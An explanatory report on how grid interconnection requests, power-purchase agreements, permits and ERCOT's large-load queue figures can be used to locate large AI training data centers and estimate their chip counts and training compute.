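# Grid interconnection and power-purchase records as evidence of large AI training sites

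## How electricity demand relates to AI computing

An AI data center is a group of buildings filled with specialized computers that train and run AI systems. Training a model means adjusting its parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and inference means running the finished model for users. The largest sites need as much electricity as a city. In the United States, a company that wants that much power has to request it from a utility or build its own power plant, which requires asking an environmental agency for a permit. Both options create records that analysts use to work out where large sites are, how big they will be, when they will start and who owns them.

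Most of the records are in megawatts (MW), but questions about AI are usually about computing, such as how many chips a site holds and how large a model its owner could train there. Converting megawatts to computing takes a few steps of arithmetic. Only the first number in the calculation comes from a power record. The others are equipment specifications and assumptions, some much more reliable than others.

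### Why a training site needs so much power

Training computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in months, a developer has to run a very large number of chips at once, packed tightly because they constantly exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one current Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

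AI chips use less than half of a site's electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps an open database of AI data centers, estimates that at peak operation about 41 of every 100 watts entering the site reach the AI chips. Another 22 go to processors, memory and other parts in the same servers, and 9 go to switches and other computing equipment outside the servers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the rest. All the power that the computing equipment uses becomes heat, so a site needs more cooling capacity as it adds computers.

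Facility power is the peak demand of a whole site, and IT power is the part of it that reaches computing equipment. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined facility power of 20.4 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of MW), of which 15.7 GW is IT power. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. One gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

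The economics discourage developers from limiting their power needs by running fewer chips for longer, though they could in principle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking. Leaving chips idle for lack of electricity wastes most of that investment, and Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. Efficiency gains have not reduced power demand so far, because developers have used them to train bigger models. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

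Splitting a training run across several sites is a more serious way around the problem. Developers may have to do this anyway, since Ostrovsky notes that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW. Fiber-optic links would then connect several data centers so they work as one machine. A developer that wanted to hide a run would have another reason to split it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act effectively as one, which is one reason they recommend prioritizing tracking chips over tracking buildings. The total power demand is still hard to avoid, but the records of a single site may show only part of a training run.

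### From a plot of land to a running site

A project passes through roughly the following steps. The order varies and several usually run in parallel.

| Step | Record | What it usually contains | Main holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Deed, zoning file, tax agreement | Place, acreage, name of the buying company | County or city |
| Connection request | Application, entry in an interconnection queue | Location, MW, voltage, desired date | Utility, sometimes the regional grid operator |
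| Engineering study | Study report | Required lines and substations, limits, cost, timetable | Utility and regional grid operator |
| Electric service agreement | Contract | Capacity, timetable, price, minimum payments | Utility and customer; state commission where it reviews the contract |
| Regulator's approval | Case file | Route and purpose of new lines and substations | State commission |
| Power purchase | Power-purchase agreement (PPA) | Generator, quantity, term | Buyer and seller |
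| Generator permit | Air-quality permit | Number and size of turbines or diesel engines | State or local environmental agency |
| Energization | Notice or approval to connect | Date from which the site may draw power | Utility and grid operator |
| Operation | Meter readings | Actual demand over time | Utility |

The connection request is the first of these records to include a figure for the project's electricity demand. RMI, an energy research organization, describes it as a formal application to the transmission provider with a proposed location, a size in megawatts, a voltage level and a desired start date. These details cover most of what an outsider would want to know, but at this stage they are only what the applicant hopes for. The application then joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects awaiting study or approval.

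Special rules apply to customers that count as large loads, which in Texas means a peak demand of at least 75 MW at one site. *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, explains that engineers then look for limits in the existing system and determine what new transmission equipment, or what restrictions on the customer, would keep the grid within its reliability standards. In San Antonio, the local utility CPS Energy collects a technical specification form, charges for the engineering analysis, and then moves on to a customer agreement.

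The study of a single large load can be split among several organizations. National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections* describes the process in the utility's part of New York. The utility first gives the developer a high-level analysis of how the load would affect the grid. If the developer goes ahead, the state's grid operator, NYISO, issues a system impact study, and the utility then produces a facility study with the required upgrades, a cost estimate and a rough timetable. Construction and energization follow. Someone who found only the high-level analysis would know the size of the request but not what it would take to serve it.

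A project that needs new high-voltage lines goes before a state commission, and the records often don't name the customer. In September 2024 Dominion, the main electric utility in Virginia, applied for permission to build a 230-kilovolt line and a substation called Centreport in Stafford County. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order for Notice and Hearing* (2024) describes the project's purpose as serving "a data center customer", and the commission's *Final Order* (2025), issued almost nine months after the application, uses the same description. An analyst can get the location and equipment from the case file but has to look for the owner in land records or permits.

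A regional grid operator's planning documents can reveal a project earlier. Dominion (2025), a plan submitted to PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, lists a rural cooperative's request for a new 230-kilovolt delivery point to serve a data center customer. The entry lists two planning meetings, one on the need in October 2023 and one on the solution in July 2024. A reader of PJM's meeting papers could have known about the site more than a year before the plan came out.

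The next two records, power-purchase agreements (PPAs) and air permits, concern the source of the electricity and need more careful reading. A PPA is a long-term contract to buy a generator's output, physically or only financially, so it need not describe the site's own supply. Microsoft planned a 250 MW solar project alongside its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but Epoch AI points out that the panels were meant to offset power from natural gas, not to supply the building. Air permits describe equipment at the site itself, such as the diesel generators that nearly every data center keeps for emergencies. Plans for one of Amazon's sites for the AI developer Anthropic included 238 of them. Under Title V of the federal Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. A gigawatt of diesel generators could pass that limit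 within hours, which is why they remain a backup.

A site is energized once it has a physical grid connection and permission to draw power, but it may draw almost nothing that day. Large campuses open building by building, and even a finished one seldom runs at full capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Only the utility's meter shows how much of its permitted power a site actually draws. If the site also generates power on its own side of the meter, known as behind-the-meter generation, the meter records only the power it takes from the grid. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on natural gas generated on site and connect to the grid afterwards. An analyst who relied on grid records alone would have dated its start too late and underestimated its early size.

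### Which regulator sees what

Authority over electricity supply to data centers is divided between federal and state regulators, and the division has been shifting during 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while state commissions regulate service to final customers, including data centers. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026) writes that FERC and the states have defined roles in connecting power plants, but that authority over standards and procedures for connecting large loads is less clear. Rural cooperatives also have different overseers from investor-owned utilities. A presentation for ESIG's large-load task force lists limited transparency of queues among the problems common to every type of transmission company.

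On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators either to justify their existing rules for large loads or to propose changes. The order addressed to California, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that has a peak demand of 50 MW or more, connects at more than 69 kilovolts, and does not share its connection with a power plant. The Department of Energy proposal that led to the orders used a lower threshold of 20 MW, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. These thresholds affect the available evidence because a project below its region's threshold may go through the utility's ordinary process and never appear on a list of large loads.

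According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC claimed exclusive authority in these orders over the terms of interstate transmission service on behalf of large loads, the studies behind that service, and the resulting upgrades to the shared network. Siting and retail rates stay with the states. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that on October 9 the commission rejected the grid operator PJM's plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction. One part that went ahead, a Large Load Registry due to start on October 12, is useful as a record because utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

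Six grid operators answered FERC's June orders by mid-November. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a survey by the law firm Holland & Knight dated December 1, covers all six sets of filings. Some of the proposals would make more information public. MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, wants a public dashboard, and NYISO would post summaries of required upgrades. NYISO would also treat projects within two miles and two electrical junctions of each other as one load, which would make it harder to avoid the threshold by filing one campus as several smaller projects. PJM would use its registry as a baseline and study any increase above it. These were still proposals as of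 December 2026, and PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect in March 2027. The six operators do not include the Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority over rates.

### From megawatts to chips, and from chips to training

Suppose an analyst has a reliable figure for facility power. The first conversion uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power or energy to that used by computing equipment. In Epoch AI's version:

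Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Estimating a site's IT power from a connection request or service agreement requires its peak PUE, because these records concern the highest demand the site can make, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. Company reports usually give PUE as an average of energy over a year. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for a different value. Using Google's annual average in place of 1.2 would overstate a site's IT power by about 10%.

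The second conversion goes from IT power to chips:

Chips = IT power / (server power per chip × IT overhead)

Server power per chip is a server's rated power divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes each chip's share of the power used by memory, ordinary processors and internal networking. IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chip types, based on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design.

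The last step gives the size of a training run:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a real run achieves. It is always well below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A waiting chip can still draw substantial power, so a site at 90% of its electrical capacity may achieve far less than 90% of its arithmetic capacity.

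A site with a facility power of 100 MW and a peak PUE of 1.3, close to the ratio across Epoch AI's 99 sites, has about 77 MW of IT power. This example assumes that the site uses Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. The overhead of 1.14 raises this to 1,454 W, so the site can power about 53,000 chips. Each H100 has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At an assumed utilization of 35%, the whole site performs about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 2.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

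That is nearly three times the 10²⁶ that Ostrovsky gives for recent frontier runs, from a site much smaller than the gigawatt campuses. But the estimate is less precise than it looks. The following results are for the same 100 MW over the same 90 days, with the assumptions changed one at a time and then all together.

| Assumption changed | Chips | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None (peak PUE 1.3, H100, 8-bit, 35%) | 53,000 | 2.85 × 10²⁶ |
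| Peak PUE 1.2 | 57,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak PUE 1.4 | 49,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell chips in place of H100s | 37,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit numbers in place of 8-bit | 53,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilization 20% | 53,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilization 50% | 53,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All unfavorable (1.4, H100, 16-bit, 20%) | 49,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| All favorable (1.2, Blackwell, 8-bit, 50%) | 40,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |

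The Blackwell rows assume that each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack is rated at 1,200 W and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and they use Epoch AI's factor of 1.53 to account for the rest of the server. The top of the range is ten times the bottom, and PUE, the assumption closest to the power record, contributes least to that spread. The number of chips varies much less than the number of operations. A power record is therefore fairly good evidence of how much hardware a site can run, but much weaker evidence of what a developer could train on it.

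Assuming the wrong number format can throw off an estimate of computing power by a factor of two. A chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but with less precision. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so it uses the 8-bit speed in its estimates. Nvidia's data sheets normally list double that speed, which applies only when a calculation can skip many of its terms ("sparsity"), so analysts have to halve the listed figure. Chip counts can also be off by a factor of two, because Nvidia sells a "superchip" that contains two Blackwell processors. A report of 50,000 units may therefore mean 50,000 processors or 100,000. Epoch AI has found that the lower number is usually right.

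The same formulas can be used in reverse to estimate how much power a known model's training needed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a 90-day run of that size needs about 93,000 H100s and 175 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's own hardware figure is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the run length and utilization used here are guesses.

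The site's power is harder to compare. xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and Ostrovsky gives a figure of 140 MW for the site, which the company brought online in 122 days. The formula gives 96,000 H100s if that figure is IT power, but only 74,000 if it is facility power with a peak PUE of 1.3. Press reports and company announcements often give a power figure without specifying which kind it is.

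### What rests on the record and what does not

In the worked example, a power record could supply only the 100 MW figure, and the meaning of that figure depends on the type of record. A connection request gives the power the applicant hopes to use, a service agreement gives the contractual maximum, and a meter gives actual demand. Peak PUE is an assumption with a fairly narrow range, which an analyst can narrow further by identifying the operator and the type of cooling. Server power per chip is a published specification, but an analyst can use it only if they know which chip the site uses.

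Identifying the chips at a site usually requires evidence from outside the electricity system. Where Epoch AI lacks direct information, it looks at the owner's recent chip purchases and assumes that the chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own processors. This method works for companies with predictable purchases but is weaker for landlords who rent space to undisclosed tenants. Tenancy is common because AI developers lease much of their computing from cloud companies, often on secret terms. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures, which rely heavily on satellite images, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors about the chips add to that uncertainty.

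Nothing in the connection file supports the figures for utilization and duration. An analyst can include idle time in the utilization figure or treat it as a separate factor, but doing both counts it twice. The calculation also assumes that the whole site spends 90 days on one training run. Developers use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers, and Ostrovsky cites estimates for three AI companies in which final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing. The 2.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore what the site could do if its owner devoted it to a single model, and the largest run in a typical quarter would probably be smaller.

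### How better chips change the meaning of a megawatt

Because chips differ so much, analysts usually express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its computing speed. Epoch AI calculates this number by dividing the site's total peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 100 MW site with 37,000 Blackwell chips has about 93,000 H100-equivalents, while the same site filled with H100s would have 53,000. The unit measures only computing speed, so multiplying a site's H100-equivalents by the power of one H100 overstates the electricity the site needs if its chips are newer.

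Computing per watt rises with each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If both trends describe the same leading sites, computing per watt there has doubled about every 23 months. On that trend, a 100 MW connection in 2026 would support roughly twice the computing of one in 2024, and the grid paperwork would not show the difference. An operator can also install new chips in an existing building under the same service agreement.

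As chips become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing needs a smaller site. On the assumptions above, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 35 MW of facility power with H100s and about 20 MW with Blackwell chips. Both are well under the 75 MW at which Texas applies its large-load rules and under the 50 MW threshold that FERC has suggested. Frontier developers build far larger sites because they want larger models sooner. But a developer repeating a run that was recently at the frontier could use a connection that many American grid operators would not classify as a large load.

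## Requests to connect to the grid

By late July 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 GW of large loads to the Texas grid, more than twenty times the combined facility power of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Some of those requests are for campuses already under construction, while others are for land that a developer hopes to sell. An analyst using a request as evidence needs to know what the applicant had to do to file it and how far the project has progressed since. Texas is a good place to study this because its queue is large and ERCOT has published regular totals since 2022.

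### How a request moves through the Texas process

Until March 2022, each Texas transmission utility handled connection requests from large customers in its own area. ERCOT then set up an interim central process because so many large customers wanted to connect within two years, and formal rules began to replace it on December 15, 2025. Under both the interim process and the new rules, the customer applies to the local transmission utility, which collects a fee and technical details and then notifies ERCOT. ERCOT gives the project an identification number.

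The details go on a Load Information Form, which ERCOT (2025) introduced along with the formal rules. The most useful part for estimating a site's size and timing is the Load Commissioning Plan, a schedule of how the customer intends to reach peak demand. A customer that eventually wants 1 GW might plan to draw only 100 MW in the first year. The utility also has to know the type of load, the connection point and the control systems, and it must tell ERCOT if any of these changes materially. Replacing a planned data center with a hydrogen plant, for example, may require a new study. Engineers use these fields to predict how a site will behave electrically, so they have little reason to ask which AI developer will rent the building or how much of its computing will go to training.

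ERCOT and the affected utilities agree on the scope of the study at a kickoff meeting. The utility then uses computer models to check whether the new load would overload equipment, whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, and whether protective devices could handle a short circuit. ERCOT has ten business days to review the draft report and can extend that period by another 20. It has ten more for the final report. If the grid cannot serve the full request by the desired date, the utility revises the commissioning plan to match when new lines will be finished. An approved plan can therefore start with less power than requested and reach the full amount later.

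Once ERCOT approves the studies, the customer has 180 days to sign the necessary agreements, provide financial security and authorize construction of the connection. ERCOT can cancel a project that misses this deadline if the utility does not explain its status within another 30 days. The interim process set no date by which a customer had to energize.

Studying projects one at a time stopped working as the queue grew. Each study has to assume which other large loads will be on the grid. Many requests are for 1 GW or more, so adding or removing just one can change the result. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new process in which ERCOT studies all eligible projects together. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero.

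### Generators have names, loads have totals

Developers of power plants also apply to connect, but the public can usually follow their projects one by one. FERC's standard procedures require transmission providers to post each generator request with its capacity, county, connection point, planned start date and status, although the developer's name can stay off the list until the developer signs an agreement. ERCOT also lists generators individually. For example, its *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) includes a solar farm called Austin Bayou, with its project number, size (753.4 MW), planned start date (June 1, 2027) and connecting utility.

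For large loads, ERCOT publishes only totals. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, from an independent website that compiles ERCOT's slides into a dataset, attributes this to a market rule that allows publication only in aggregate. In its breakdown by utility, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) also merges every category with fewer than five customers, because such a small total might reveal a customer. The published figures show how many megawatts are under study in Texas, but not whether a particular campus is among them. Many utilities in other states release even less, and often disclose their totals only in earnings presentations or testimony to regulators.

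Transmission plans provide some of the missing information. The monthly update that itemizes generators also lists proposed grid upgrades, and some of their names show that they would serve new loads. The Medina County Large Load Additions Project would cost $492 million, and a project to connect loads and strengthen the grid south of Dallas and Fort Worth would cost almost $2.9 billion. Such an entry narrows the location to a county or region, and its cost gives a rough idea of how much new demand the utility expects. It doesn't establish that the customer is a data center, since one upgrade that ERCOT finished reviewing in April was for a green ammonia plant.

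### How the Texas queue reached 474 GW

| Date | Queue (GW) | Large loads observed operating (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 | |
| End of 2024 | 63 | |
| November 2025 | 226 | 5.3 |
| March 2026 | about 410 | |
| April 2026 | 446 | 5.9 |
| June 2026 | 438 | |
| Late July 2026 | 474 | |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025), and those for September 2022 and March 2026 come from lli-radar. Large data centers made up about 77% of the queue in November 2025 and, according to ERCOT (2026), nearly 90% by June 2026.

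Much of the growth came from a single batch of 137 submissions, which ERCOT disclosed in March 2026 that it had recently received. They total about 140 GW by 2036, averaging just over 1 GW each. Requests of that size were already common. In *Large Load Update*, Henry, the chief engineer of the organization that oversees grid reliability in Texas, counted 80 projects above 1 GW shortly after the queue passed 200 GW. Most of the projects then in the queue were planned to start by the second quarter of 2028.

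By July the queue was more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever served. State regulators do not treat the queue as a forecast. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here," according to the National Law Review.

ERCOT's breakdown by status supports him. In its monthly report for April 2026, ERCOT (2026) divided the queue as follows.

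| Status | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Agreements, security and other requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operational | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Nearly three-quarters of the queue was in the category for requests with no study ready for ERCOT to review. This category includes new applications, projects whose utilities are still working on the study, and requested megawatts that ERCOT has reviewed and declined to approve. Those megawatts stay there until someone finds a way to serve them or the customer drops the request.

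ERCOT calculates the operating figure by adding up the highest demand it has observed at each site, even if the sites peaked at different times. The bottom two rows add up to 9.1 GW, close to the 9,042 MW that ERCOT reported in March as the total approved to energize. This suggests that the "not operational" row includes approved capacity that running sites have not yet used, as well as sites that have not started.

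The March slides contain a lower operating figure of 3,883 MW, the sum of each site's peak within one month. The sites' highest combined draw at any one moment that month was 3,801 MW. ERCOT labels the month as March 2025, but the presentation is dated March 13, 2026. If the label is a misprint, the sites were using less than half of their approved capacity in early 2026. If the label is correct, the demand figure is a year older than the approvals next to it on the slide, and comparing the two is of little use. The 5.9 GW figure from April is safer to use.

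### Why the share operating is not a completion rate

Dividing the load in operation by the load in the queue doesn't measure how often requests lead to working sites. lli-radar correctly calculates this ratio as 0.9% from the March figures, but describes it as "a 0.9% funnel from request to reality."

Most sites operating in early 2026 had applied when the queue was far smaller, and most of the queue consists of requests too recent to have been built. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the share operating fell from 2.3% to 1.3%, although the operating load rose by 11%. Without the 140 GW added by the March submissions, the April share would have been 1.9%. Dividing April's 5.9 GW of operating load by the September 2022 queue gives 15%. None of these percentages is a completion rate, and they depend heavily on which queue is used as the denominator.

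The two figures also measure different quantities, since the operating figure is measured demand and the queue consists of requested maximums. A finished campus that asked for 500 MW and peaks at 350 MW would look only 70% complete. Duplicate requests lower the ratio further by inflating the queue, while cancellations raise it because ERCOT removes canceled projects from the total.

Calculating a real completion rate would require following every request from a given year until the site energized, the customer withdrew or a set period ran out. Outsiders can do this for power plants because the entries have names and numbers. For Texas loads, only ERCOT and the utilities have the records. In early 2026, ERCOT considered reducing its demand forecast by a comparable "realization rate" based on how many data centers and similar loads had energized when expected, according to Data Center Frontier's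 *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. It ultimately recommended counting the loads that qualified for Batch Zero instead.

### What Batch Zero sorted

Developers had to submit technical studies and other documents by July 10, 2026, to enter Batch Zero. ERCOT then placed each project in one of three classes. A "base load" is a project whose earlier studies or place in an approved transmission plan effectively reserve capacity for it. The term does not refer to steady demand here. A "studied load" has completed part of the process and will receive all, some or none of its request, depending on what the grid can support. An "excluded load" has to wait for a later batch.

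ERCOT issued provisional classifications on September 3, and Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), a note from a law firm to its clients, says that developers who wanted to dispute theirs had three business days. The National Law Review reports these results:

| Class | Projects | GW | Average size (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 | 325 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | 809 |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 | 810 |

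Base-load projects in the Texas queue are on average less than half the size of the others, so the largest campuses tend to have the least settled claims to power. A developer's announcement of a gigawatt site therefore deserves more doubt than an announcement of a 300 MW site.

The three classes add up to 496.5 GW, more than the 474 GW in the whole queue, even though they cover only 735 projects and the queue reportedly held more than 1,800. The two totals must use different rules or dates, but the National Law Review gives both without reconciling them. The most likely explanation is that ERCOT's April total included only load that would arrive by 2033, while the March submissions ran to 2036. A count of each project's full eventual size would be higher than one with a cutoff. Developers may also have revised their requests when they filed for Batch Zero. Until ERCOT reconciles the figures,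 the classes are best read as a breakdown of the projects it sorted, not as shares of the 474 GW queue.

The figures were also provisional. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports ERCOT's warning that the numbers would change. It gives a total of 191.8 GW for the 362 projects that ERCOT included, which is 2.5 GW less than the two classes in the table combined.

Even the 66.4 GW of base load equals roughly three-quarters of the highest demand recorded in Texas. These developers have not yet faced the main test of their commitment. By a deadline planned for June 2027, they must post financial security for their projects and prove that they control their sites. ERCOT expects to publish the final transmission plan in fall 2027.

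Batch Zero also changes how megawatts in the queue relate to a site's power use. A customer that builds its own generation can reduce the grid capacity it needs, so its allocation may be well below the site's facility power. Another option gives customers earlier access if they let ERCOT cut their consumption when local lines are congested. Their allocation may match the site's facility power, but they won't always be able to use all of it.

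### Deposits, site control and duplicate requests

A speculative request costs little compared with what it might be worth. Connecting to the grid can take years, and land that comes with a promise of power sells for more than land without one. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus can apply in three places and build wherever power is available first. Until the developer withdraws the other two, the campus adds 1,500 MW to the total capacity requested.

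Texas tried to discourage this with Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025. The law directs regulators to write new financial and disclosure standards for loads of 75 MW or more, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Applicants must pay a study fee, make a financial commitment, and show control of the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one.

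These measures screen out different applicants. The study fee mainly stops casual inquiries. A proposed version of the commission's rule set it at at least $300,000 for loads of 250 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site. For Batch Zero, most projects had to put up security of $50,000 per MW by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt campus, or less than 0.2% of the roughly $29 billion it would cost to build, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates. Security of that size would deter a land speculator without backers but not a well-funded company that wants to keep several options open.

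Site control ties a request to a specific piece of land. This may be the most useful requirement for an outside analyst, because deeds are public even when connection requests are not. But an option to buy land is cheaper than the land itself, so a rule that accepted options would screen out far fewer projects than one that required a purchase or lease. The requirement to disclose duplicate requests does not extend across states, so a company can have one request in Texas and another in Ohio or Virginia without telling either utility about the other. The disclosures also go to the utility rather than the public, so outside analysts cannot use them to remove duplicates from the published totals.

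A site's owner can also change between the application and the start of operation. In November 2026 the commission's staff proposed a standard connection agreement for large loads and asked for comments on whether to prohibit customers from transferring it. If transfers remain possible, a developer can secure a place on the grid and sell it to an AI company that is not named in any of the earlier documents.

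AEP Texas, a utility that already applies several of these criteria, reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that complied with Senate Bill 6, 88% of it data centers and crypto mines. Yet in the April breakdown, ERCOT counted only 22 GW across all its utilities that had met its requirements but still lacked approval to energize. The utility and the grid operator evidently use different standards, so an analyst who sees "contracted" in a company presentation should check which conditions the customer has met.

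### What happened when AEP Ohio raised the price

The experience of AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas, gives a rough idea of how many requests disappear when applicants have to commit serious money. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. In July 2025 state regulators approved a tariff that requires new large data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio reportedly had about 30 GW of data center requests before the tariff and 13 GW afterwards.

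If the drop consisted entirely of speculative requests, they made up 57% of the queue. That explanation is plausible, because a developer who had filed the same project in several states would have a strong reason to withdraw once each filing carried a long-term bill. But the before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the drop may have other causes. The requests had piled up during a pause of more than two years, and some applicants had probably built elsewhere without withdrawing. Others may have switched to on-site gas generation, which removes a request from the utility's queue even though the data center still goes ahead.

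The tariff also gives developers a reason to request less capacity. Developers have reason to request more than their first buildings will need when a request is nearly free, but one that must pay for 85% of its contracted capacity might cut a request from 1 GW to 600 MW. That would shrink the queue by 400 MW without removing a site. Some real projects may also have dropped out because their developers couldn't provide the required financial guarantees. The drop is strong evidence that requests respond to cost, but it doesn't show how much came from duplicates and how much from projects that moved, shrank or ran out of money. Nor does it show that AEP Ohio will connect all of the remaining 13 GW.

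### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit data centers waiting to connect. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more approval to energize. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes two separate efforts: a check of the sworn statements behind each Batch Zero application, and a community impact survey of data centers and crypto mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet energized, whether or not they are in Batch Zero.

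For verification, a developer must submit evidence that it is ready to build, such as a deed or lease and permits. Forms on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page require a company representative to swear to the answers and list every supporting document. ERCOT will remove a project from Batch Zero if it finds a materially false statement or the developer fails to respond in time. These requirements make a verified classification much better evidence than an ordinary queue entry.

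The survey has more than 250 questions in nine parts, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*. Several parts would help fill gaps in connection requests. Answers about cooling technology could narrow an estimate of peak PUE, answers about on-site power would reveal supply that a grid request leaves out, and answers about ownership and controlling interests could identify the parent company behind an unfamiliar name. The survey went to 247 large projects and 214 medium ones, which requested 25 to 75 MW. Some of the medium sites are big enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, even though they fall below the Texas threshold for large loads.

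Almost all of this information is confidential. About 95% of the projects responded, but ERCOT had promised to release their answers only in aggregate. It later asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By December 3 only six projects had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. ERCOT then asked for each site's county instead of its coordinates, but it won't let companies choose which of the other answers to release. It plans to publish the voluntary disclosures in January 2027 and will not name the projects that refused. If few companies volunteer, they will probably be those with the least to hide or the most to gain from publicity, so their answers will be poor evidence about the rest.

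The audit's survey does not cover data centers that are already energized, including any large training site now running on the ERCOT grid. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause does not apply to sites that generate all their own power or to parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid.

The pause also distorts ERCOT's regular statistics. While it lasts, the total approved to energize cannot rise for large data centers, even if their owners finish more buildings. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) warns that the delay in final classifications will hold up ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and could delay a report on generating capacity due in December. As of November 28, the National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause. ERCOT's findings are due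 on December 10, and the commission is scheduled to discuss them a week later.

### Whether other regions will publish more

FERC's June 18 orders cover PJM, MISO, NYISO, the Southwest Power Pool, and the grid operators for California and New England. Utility Dive reported that FERC had concluded most operators' rules were inadequate for the growth in data centers. According to Texas RE (2026), FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond and 30 days to report whether they would have enough generation to meet demand.

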